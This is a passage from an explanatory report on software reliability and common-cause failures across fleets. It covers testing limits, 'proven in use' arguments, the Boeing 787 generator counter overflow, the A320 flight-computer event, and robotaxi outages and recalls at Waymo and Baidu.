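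NIST still recommends combinatorial testing but acknowledges that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cites several studies in which tests of all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Exhaustive testing is possible only for fairly small programs, so these studies don't show whether the same is true for a car or a robot.

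The trigger at Tyler was simple by this measure. The operator had to change the mode after reaching the command line and finish within 8 seconds. Tests of all pairs or triples of factors could have included it if the testers had listed editing speed as a factor. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, likewise conclude that combination tests can find faults with indirect triggers, such as timing, with high assurance, but only if the indirect factors are present during the tests.

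Musa's method, which runs tests in proportion to use, can measure a failure rate but spends little time on unusual situations. Combination testing covers unusual and common settings alike, so it can reveal faults that Musa's method would probably miss. However, the share of combination tests that fail doesn't measure how often customers will experience a failure. Neither method can include a factor that nobody has listed.

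### Wear, local differences and growing trust

A machine's operating profile can change even when the operator and task stay the same. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, review 186 studies and describe how wear, battery depletion and payload changes gradually make a machine differ from its designers' mathematical model. A drone with a new battery and no cargo may respond exactly as the model predicts, while an older one carrying a package responds more slowly. A fault in how the software handles slow responses would then appear mainly in old, heavily loaded units, which are the least likely to have been tested before release.

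Local configuration can affect both the chance of a failure and the harm it does. When different clinics simulated the Therac-25 fault, they measured very different doses. Leveson and Turner explain that the software had adjusted the starting pulse rate to a different value on each machine, so the number of pulses in the 0.3 seconds before shutdown varied. Maintenance mattered too. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator could not see or hear that the patient was in trouble.

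Large growth in use brings more of these differences at once. Kuhn and colleagues observe that when use of an application jumps, components that have run for months without trouble suddenly show errors. New customers may install it on different equipment or have records with combinations of values that no earlier customer had. A robotaxi company that opens in a new city similarly changes its operational profile.

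Operators also adjust to a machine's behavior. The Therac-25 often stopped or delayed treatment, and at Tyler this had never caused anything worse than inconvenience. Continuing after a pause had become normal, so when the machine stopped on 21 March, the operator immediately pressed the key to continue. The patient was getting up to fetch help when he felt a second shock.

As drivers come to trust a driver-assistance system, even a fairly small loss of attention can make harmful failures much more frequent without any change in the software. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the system makes a dangerous steering error once every 1,000 hours, and that a new, wary driver corrects 99% of these errors. An uncorrected error then occurs once every 100,000 hours. If months of smooth driving make the driver less attentive and the share of corrected errors falls to 95%, an uncorrected error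 occurs once every 20,000 hours, which is five times as often. Short trials with alert test drivers would measure only the lower rate.

### Why "proven in use" claims fail when use changes

Companies often want to reuse software that has run for years without trouble. They argue that it is "proven in use", meaning that its operating record shows it is reliable enough for the new job. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a company that has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it for a safety function that may fail at most once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, 30 million failure-free hours would be enough for 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, so the record looks more than sufficient.

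They argue that such a claim generally won't work, because the record rarely meets the conditions that the mathematics requires:

- Someone must have detected and recorded every failure, including failures that other failures hid.
- The chance of failure must have been constant, and each run must have been independent of earlier ones. An operating system may carry information from one input to the next for as long as it is running.
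- The inputs in the new use must have the same distribution as those in the record.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings can have affected the results.

One of their examples is software with a maintenance mode that a specific combination of inputs switches on. In this mode, the software doesn't perform its normal safety function. The operating record would usually leave out maintenance work, so it would contain no such failures. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time, even though the new inputs differ from the old ones in only one respect.

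A record of 100 million hours without a failure supports a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence. If the new application produced the maintenance combination once every 10,000 hours, the actual rate would be 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 3,000 times higher. Another 100 million hours in the old application would not have revealed the difference.

Their other example shows that even the developers may not know which conditions matter. The developer of an application had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

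Bishop and Bloomfield describe the same effect in software with several modes of use. The clock for their limit on the remaining failure rate effectively restarts whenever the software enters a mode it has not used before. Suppose a program has 25 faults in each of two modes. After 1 million hours in the first mode, the limit is one failure in about 109,000 hours. After the program's first 1,000 hours in the second mode, the limit there is one failure in about 109 hours. If the program keeps using both modes, these peaks in the failure-rate limit become less important over time.

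Taken literally, the requirement for an identical distribution would rule out almost every use of past experience, since no two years of operation are exactly alike. A limit on how much the distribution changes is more practical. A fault's failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs that trigger it, so if no input (including any history the software remembers) becomes more than ten times as frequent, the failure rate cannot rise more than tenfold. An assessor who can justify that factor could still use the old record by making the claim ten times weaker.

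This does not help with inputs that never occurred before, because multiplying zero past exposure by any factor still gives zero, so they need separate evidence. If new situations will make up 1% of use, and the whole system may fail at most once in 10 million hours, its failure rate in those situations must be below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours spent entirely in the new situations, however long the old record is.

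## How many units fail together when each passes its tests?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that units fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several units fail from one shared cause. This can happen in a fleet in three ways. Identical software may meet the same trigger in every unit at once. Units may use up a shared resource, such as the staff who help them remotely. Stopped units may also block other units or the people around them. Testing one unit measures how often it fails, but can't show how many others would fail at the same time.

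### The same average with very different bad days

Suppose that a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and that each one stops and needs human help on one day in a thousand. The company can expect:

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 stop a day

If the stops are independent, 37% of days have no stops and another 37% have exactly one. A support team that can help five robots a day will be overloaded only about once every four or five years.

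Now suppose every stop comes from a single trigger, such as a failure of the server that all the robots depend on. The trigger occurs on one day in a thousand and stops all of them. The average is still one stop a day.

| | Independent stops | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no stops | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with more than five stops | 0.06% | 0.1% |
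| Usual number of stops on such a day | 6 | 1,000 |
| Time the team needs to help them all | 2 days | 200 days |

Days that overload the team are only slightly more common with the shared trigger, but the overload is far larger.

A tester with one robot can't tell whether stops are independent or come from a trigger shared by all the robots, because the robot stops on one day in a thousand either way. Adding robots to the test doesn't make a shared trigger appear any sooner. If 30 robots run for 100 days, the chance of at least one stop is 95% when stops are independent. With a shared trigger, it is only about 10%, because the 3,000 robot-days include only 100 days on which the trigger could occur. By the rule of three, a company with a fleet of any size would need 3,000 days without a stop, or just over eight years, to show with 95% confidence that such a trigger occurs on no more than one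 day in a thousand.

In a larger fleet, this kind of failure therefore affects more units but doesn't happen sooner, whereas independent failures do. Local triggers are a partial exception, because a company in ten cities will have about ten times as many power cuts as a company in one, though each cut stops only the robots in that city.

Real fleets usually lie between these extremes. If n units each stop with probability p on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between the stops of any two units, then the variance of the daily total is:

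np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The correlation between units' stops is 0 if they stop independently and 1 if they always stop together. A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice between two robots. But compared with independent stops, it makes the variance in the number of robots stopped at once 11 times larger in a fleet of 1,000 and about 100 times larger in a fleet of 10,000.

### The Boeing 787's generator counter

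Engineers install several copies of critical equipment so that the others can take over if one fails. The Boeing 787 has four main generator control units, one for each engine-mounted generator. In April 2015, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive (a legally binding safety order) because a software counter in each unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode (Federal Register, 2015). If all four units had started at the same time, they would enter this mode together. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight, and the crew could lose control.

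The directive doesn't give the counter's size, but 248 days is what one would expect from a signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second. Such a counter has room for 2³¹ steps:

2³¹ ÷ (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.6 days

Having four units would have been excellent protection against independent failures. If each unit failed at a random hour about once in 248 days, the chance of all four failing in the same given hour would be:

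(1 ÷ 5,952)⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶

Four counters that started together are certain to fail together once the power has been on long enough. Starting the units on different days would have kept their failures days apart, even with the same faulty software.

Boeing found the overflow in laboratory testing when airlines were already flying the aircraft. Short test runs would never have revealed the fault, no matter how many units Boeing tested. An engineer could also have found it by calculating how long each counter in the program takes to reach its maximum value.

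The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour of labor at $85. If an airline missed one shutdown, the next would still come by day 240. In 2018, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced the shutdowns with a requirement to install new software.

The same thing can happen across a fleet. A manufacturer that updates 10,000 robots overnight may also restart their counters within a few hours of each other.

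### Waymo in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's driverless robotaxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but a car would occasionally ask remote staff to confirm its choice before crossing. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes a company statement that the cars successfully handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo said the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A longer extract published by Stanford CIS, a law school center, adds that the requests formed a backlog and some responses came late.

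The cars' behavior would look sensible in a test of one car at one dark signal. The car asks for help, an idle staff member answers within seconds, and the car crosses. But the outcome depends on how many other cars are asking at the same time.

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly the delay can grow. Ten staff each need two minutes per request, so together they can answer 300 an hour. On a normal day, 30 requests arrive each hour and almost none has to wait. During an outage, 400 arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After three hours, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait:

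300 ÷ 300 per hour = 1 hour

If 290 requests had arrived each hour, the staff would have kept up and most cars would have waited only briefly. A trial at half or even three-quarters of capacity would give little warning of what happens just above capacity. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then much of the fleet has stopped.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought the company should have suspended service earlier. His description of the overload is fair, but the software also contributed, because it determined how often the cars requested help.

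During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then began updating the software across its fleet to give each car more information about regional power outages. If this lets cars cross dark signals with fewer requests to staff, it will reduce the staff's workload. It also gives every car the same new source of information, so an error in that source could affect all of them.

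### Cars that block other cars

Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis in images from that Saturday were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car as though it were alone.

Blocking can multiply a small number of stops. Suppose that each stopped car causes an average of r other robotaxis to stop, and that each of those has the same effect. One initial stop then leads to a total of:

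1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

For a single car on test, r is zero. If r is 0.4, each initial stop leaves about 1.7 cars stationary. If the company then puts twice as many cars on the same streets, r doubles to 0.8 and each initial stop leaves five cars stationary. There are also twice as many initial stops, so the total number of stationary cars is six times higher. If r reaches 1, the blockage spreads until it runs out of cars or streets.

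The people around the cars may be worse off than the passengers. Axios raised the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could combine all three mechanisms, since every car in the city would be exposed to the same shaking, need help at the same time and stand in roads that ambulances need.

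### The Wuhan outage

Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped together in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, with no citywide blackout to explain it. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026).

The number of stops alone is strong evidence of a common cause. If cars in the earlier fleet of 1,000 stopped independently, the chance of 100 stopping on the same day would be less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. The police suspected a "system failure", but this early account doesn't establish whether the fault was in the cars, the network or a central server.

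Help was hard to reach in Wuhan as well. The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) describes a video of someone caught in the outage whose calls to the company went unanswered. The staff may have had too many calls, or the original fault may have disabled the help line too. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis, although the police knew of no injuries. If the failure began inside Baidu's own system, there may have been no visible warning like the dark traffic signals in San Francisco.

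### One pitch-down and 6,000 grounded aircraft

A shared design can also affect a whole fleet when only one unit has failed. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark as JetBlue Flight 1230 pitched nose down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

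A JetBlue A320 pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and the pitch-down probably occurred during a switchover between the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. These computers move control surfaces on the tail and wings. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

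On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A charged particle or a neutron can flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single-event upset. Airbus' notice to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), located the vulnerability in one type of computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104.

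The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which ordered airlines to replace L104 with an earlier version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight after 29 November. The agency warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement might put more load on the aircraft's structure than it could bear. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) said that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the modification.

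The cause is less certain than Airbus's announcement suggests. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), from the UN aviation agency's Asia and Pacific office, states that solar radiation was elevated at the time. STCE's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian space-weather center, reports that no solar particle storm was in progress that day and says a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. STCE is better placed to judge the solar record, and ICAO's paper cites no measurements. STCE also reports that Airbus had used a simulator with real aircraft components to rule out every other explanation it considered. This supports a particle strike but does not prove one, because a flipped bit leaves no lasting mark. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the computer's malfunction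 only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

New software could make hardware more vulnerable to radiation because software can contain some of the protection, as Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. On the Airbus A380's landing gear system, he and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the other two. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind and without a cross-check by another computer, but he says this is a guess.

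The radiation itself could be a shared trigger, though a much weaker one than a counter that overflows. A cosmic ray strikes one aircraft. A solar storm raises the rate of upsets in many aircraft at once, but whether a particle hits a critical bit in any one of them is still a matter of chance. STCE reports that during a storm on 11 November, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level. Suppose that the 6,000 aircraft would normally have one malfunction a month between them, and that a storm raised this rate tenfold for six hours. The expected number in those six hours would be:

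10 × 6 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.08

Under these assumptions, even a strong storm would probably cause no failures. L104 was still in service during the November storm, and EASA's two directives describe only the JetBlue event. But STCE notes that a solar storm in February 1956 was several times more intense.

One computer had failed in one aircraft, but every aircraft in the affected configuration had the same weakness, and nobody could predict which would fail next. The grounding was therefore a much larger common-cause event than the malfunction. Robotaxi recalls likewise cover every vehicle that shares a weakness, not only those that have failed.

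### How far staggered updates help

The A320 action disrupted some airlines far more than others because their aircraft had different software or equipment. American Airlines identified about 340 of its roughly 480 A320-family aircraft as needing the change, while Delta expected fewer than 50 and United had none, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*. Having an older software version to return to also shortened the grounding, and American expected the change to take about two hours for many aircraft. Industry sources quoted in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) said about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only a return to earlier software. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2025) that about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware and would be grounded for longer.

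A manufacturer can create such a mixture deliberately by sending an update to part of the fleet first. Take the 1,000 delivery robots again, and suppose that an update introduces a fault. The company installs it on 100 robots and waits for 30 days:

| Kind of fault | Chance that it appears in the 30 days |
|---|---|
| Each robot stops independently, one day in 1,000 | 95% |
| A shared trigger stops every updated robot, one day in 1,000 | 3% |

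If the shared trigger occurs during the trial, only 100 of the 1,000 robots stop. But 97% of the time it occurs later, when the whole fleet has the update. A short trial works well for faults that appear quickly but poorly for triggers that rarely occur, such as a regional blackout.

Small trials are also poor at catching rare independent failures. If Airbus had first installed L104 on only 60 of the 6,000 aircraft, it would have waited about 100 times as long, on average, for an event like JetBlue's.

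Keeping two versions in service permanently would limit the damage when a trigger occurred, but the manufacturer would have to maintain both, and units on the older version would lack the newer one's corrections. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US airlines have kept older software for a different reason, avoiding updates to the 737 Max's flight management software because of bugs. This protects them from new bugs but leaves any old ones in place.

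### Separately written programs

Two versions of one program share most of their code, so they may also share a fault. To try to avoid this, manufacturers can have separate teams write the software from scratch. The best-known test of this approach is Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defense problem. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

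The programs were individually reliable, failing on about 0.07% of the inputs on average, and six never failed. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. In some cases, different programmers had made equivalent mistakes.

This can happen without any contact between the teams if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that programs fail only on the hardest 4% of inputs, and that each program fails on 1.75% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.07%, about the same as in the experiment. The chance that two such programs fail on the same input is:

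0.04 × 0.0175² ≈ 12 in a million

Multiplying their overall failure rates would give about 0.5 in a million, but the average for a pair in the experiment was 13 in a million.

The result rules out multiplying failure rates, as Butler and Finelli also warned, but it doesn't make variety useless. The experiment's counts can be used to work out how often at least two of three randomly chosen programs would be wrong, which would defeat a majority vote:

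| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Majority vote of three, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| Majority vote of three, from the actual joint failures | About 37 |

Voting makes the system about 19 times more reliable, compared with more than 600 times if the programs had failed independently. The programs were small and written by students, so the ratio could be quite different for commercial flight software.

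For a fleet, the more relevant figure is how often a trigger that disables one design also disables another. When one program in the experiment failed, a second one chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. If a company split its robots evenly between two designs with that overlap, a trigger that disabled one design would usually leave the other half running. However, the company would have to develop two programs, and each would gather experience at half the speed.

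Different software can't protect a fleet from problems outside the software. Two robotaxi companies with entirely separate programs would still have faced the same dark traffic signals and failing cellular network in San Francisco, and each company's stopped cars could have blocked the other's.

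## Were the failures of robotaxi fleets rare, or were they missed?

Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco power outage came from many cars needing help at once. Its recalls mostly concern mistakes that one car can make alone, such as driving past a stopped school bus or into a closed freeway lane. A mistake like this might surface only in service for any of four reasons:

1. The situation was so rare that testing was unlikely to include it.
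2. The situation was common enough, but it lay outside the conditions that the company tested.
3. The company had left out a requirement or got one wrong, so a car could behave as designed and still be unsafe.
4. The company knew about the problem and kept operating the cars while it worked on a remedy.

More than one reason can apply to the same failure. The distinction matters because driving more test miles mainly helps with the first.

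### The recall record

US manufacturers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, when they find a safety defect, even if they have already corrected it. This notice starts a recall. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software wirelessly, so a recall doesn't necessarily take them off the road. These are its recalls from May 2025 to November 2026:

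| Recall filed | Failure | Vehicles | Incidents reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | At least 7 crashes | Software update, complete by late December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Driving into flood water on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy still to come |
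| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | None yet; freeway service suspended |
| November 2026 | Driving off after a police officer's signal to stop | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update, complete by 6 November 2026 |

In most cases the number of vehicles is nearly the whole fleet, and it says nothing about how often the failure happened.

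The oldest of these recalls is the clearest example of a known problem. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with thin or partly movable barriers, none of which injured anyone. According to the recall report, quoted in NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, Waymo had already identified these collisions as "an area for improvement" and was working on updates when NHTSA began its examination in May 2024. The company evidently thought the cars were safe enough to keep operating in the meantime.

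### Why the cars passed school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened it, reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were driving about two million miles a week. The agency thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

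Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had two functions that each made sense:

- One kept the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, a group that included public buses and school buses.
- The other predicted what nearby vehicles were about to do.

A software release dated 20 August changed the prediction method. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved off to clear the way. The rule about priority vehicles already existed but had not caused this behavior before the release. The failure was emergent in the sense used earlier, because neither the rule nor the new prediction method was enough to cause it alone.

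The recall report also allows a rough estimate of how often it happened. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14.5 million miles in that time:

14,500,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.2 million miles per citation

A single car driving 1,000 miles a week would average 23 years between citations. But by the rule of three, the fleet had a 95% chance of at least one citation in about 3.6 million miles, which it drove in less than two weeks. Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring on 22 September, soon after it deployed the release widely in the middle of that month. The true rate of violations was probably higher than the citation rate, since police can only cite violations that someone records.

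The tests should also be judged by how often a car drove off when it met a stopped bus, rather than by failures per mile. Waymo has not published the number of these encounters. If the car failed once in 100 encounters, 300 trials would have had a 95% chance of showing the fault, and if it failed once in 10,000, the same chance would have required 30,000 trials. Either number is small compared with the mileage needed to test for deaths.

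Rarity therefore doesn't explain this case well. Untested conditions may have contributed, because Waymo issued the release in late August and any road tests during the school holidays would have encountered few school buses. The best explanation is a wrong requirement, which gave clearing the way priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo's remedy removed that priority, and the designers could have left it out from the start.

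### Why the remedy did not end the incidents

The Austin school district in Texas had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week since the school year began. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars may not have had it, which weakens those five violations as evidence against the update.

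A violation on 1 December can't be explained that way. The bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed, the district's police chief told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). It was the 20th citation in Austin that school year. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had corrected, so at least eight of the Austin citations had either another cause or one that Waymo had not yet identified.

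One later incident certainly involved a different failure. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading students, then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. The December remedy changed how the car weighed two goals, so it could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person. Koopman lists remote staff mistakes that the car cannot correct among the main weaknesses of current robotaxi services.

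A third possible cause is visibility. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car in Atlanta had approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the stop sign. If so, changing the car's priorities would not have helped there either, unless the car could recognize from other clues that the bus was unloading.

The district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars, and an official said two or three more violations followed. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe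 into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true, and eight months without a citation would be good evidence that later changes worked if the cars met as many buses as before and the districts kept recording violations.

From November 2025, Waymo also knowingly accepted some risk. Austin's schools asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, and it refused. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. He may be right, since the five other vehicles in January suggest that human drivers do this poorly. But nobody outside the company can check his claim without knowing how many stopped buses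 its cars encountered.

### Freeway construction zones, twice

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. The company restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June.

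Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update was meant to reduce both problems and to slow a car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

The 13 incidents happened on only three dates, and the cars involved on a given day may have met the same closure. As with the blizzard, the number of separate triggers is therefore probably closer to three than to 13. No failure rate can be calculated, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage or the number of construction zones its cars passed safely.

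Eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also describes a car that drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide.

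In the November problem, as in June's, cars entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction, this time little more than three months after service resumed. It is unknown whether the two problems had the same cause. The June update may have failed to correct one of the original faults, the cars may have met a type of closure that it did not cover, or later software may have introduced a new fault. The incident counts are not enough to establish the cause. Waymo reported 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn, but it had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period, and a growing fleet may have driven many more freeway miles in the second.

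The two recalls need different explanations even if the cause turns out to be the same. In April, the company had offered freeway service to the public for only five months, so limited exposure may have played a part. But road works are common on freeways, and the Phoenix closures were planned, so the company could have learned about them before sending any cars. By October, it had known about the hazard for six months and had tried to fix it, but it underestimated the remaining risk when it judged that service could resume.

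### Flood water and police signals

The flood recall is the best candidate for a rare event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the car drove in at reduced speed and the water carried it away. Waymo reported no other event in the recall. If the fleet had kept driving two million miles a week since the previous July, it had covered roughly 180 million miles by then.

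The car had detected the water, however. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car may "slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Engineers had therefore foreseen floods and enabled the software to detect them, but the response was wrong. The car may have only slowed down because stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous. Although the flood was rare, the faulty response was part of the design, and a single trial on a flooded test track might have exposed it. A rate per mile would be almost meaningless here too, because the risk depends on how many flooded roads the cars meet.

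Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. It removed most of the exposure before anyone had corrected the software.

A collision on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where officers were directing traffic, led to the recall over police signals. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account, and Waymo's briefer description in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* is consistent with it.

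A human driver knows that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. The car's behavior suggests that it either lacked this rule or did not apply it reliably. It is not rare for a passing truck to hide an officer at a busy intersection, and testers who thought of the situation could have staged it in an afternoon. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, about four months after the collision, and kept its cars in service during that time.

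### A good average and repeated failures

These failures do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, although there were few such crashes and the margin of error was wide. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's more recent figures are similar or better, but the company publishes them itself.

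Most of the incidents behind the recalls would not appear in such a comparison. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault and none from the closed lanes in autumn 2026. The paper also covers only driving on surface streets, so it can't support any conclusion about freeways.

Even when a specific weakness does lead to crashes, an average over all driving can hide it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped school bus. A robotaxi has 85% fewer of the other 99, but ten times as many at school buses:

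99 × 0.15 + 1 × 10 ≈ 25 crashes

The robotaxi has 75% fewer serious crashes overall than the human driver but is ten times as dangerous to children getting off a bus. Choosing the robotaxi would save lives, and so would fixing its behavior at school buses. Waymo appears to have accepted this reasoning, because its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

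Deaths are still too rare to support either side of this argument. Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, well short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death for a comparison with human drivers.

### What counts as an edge case

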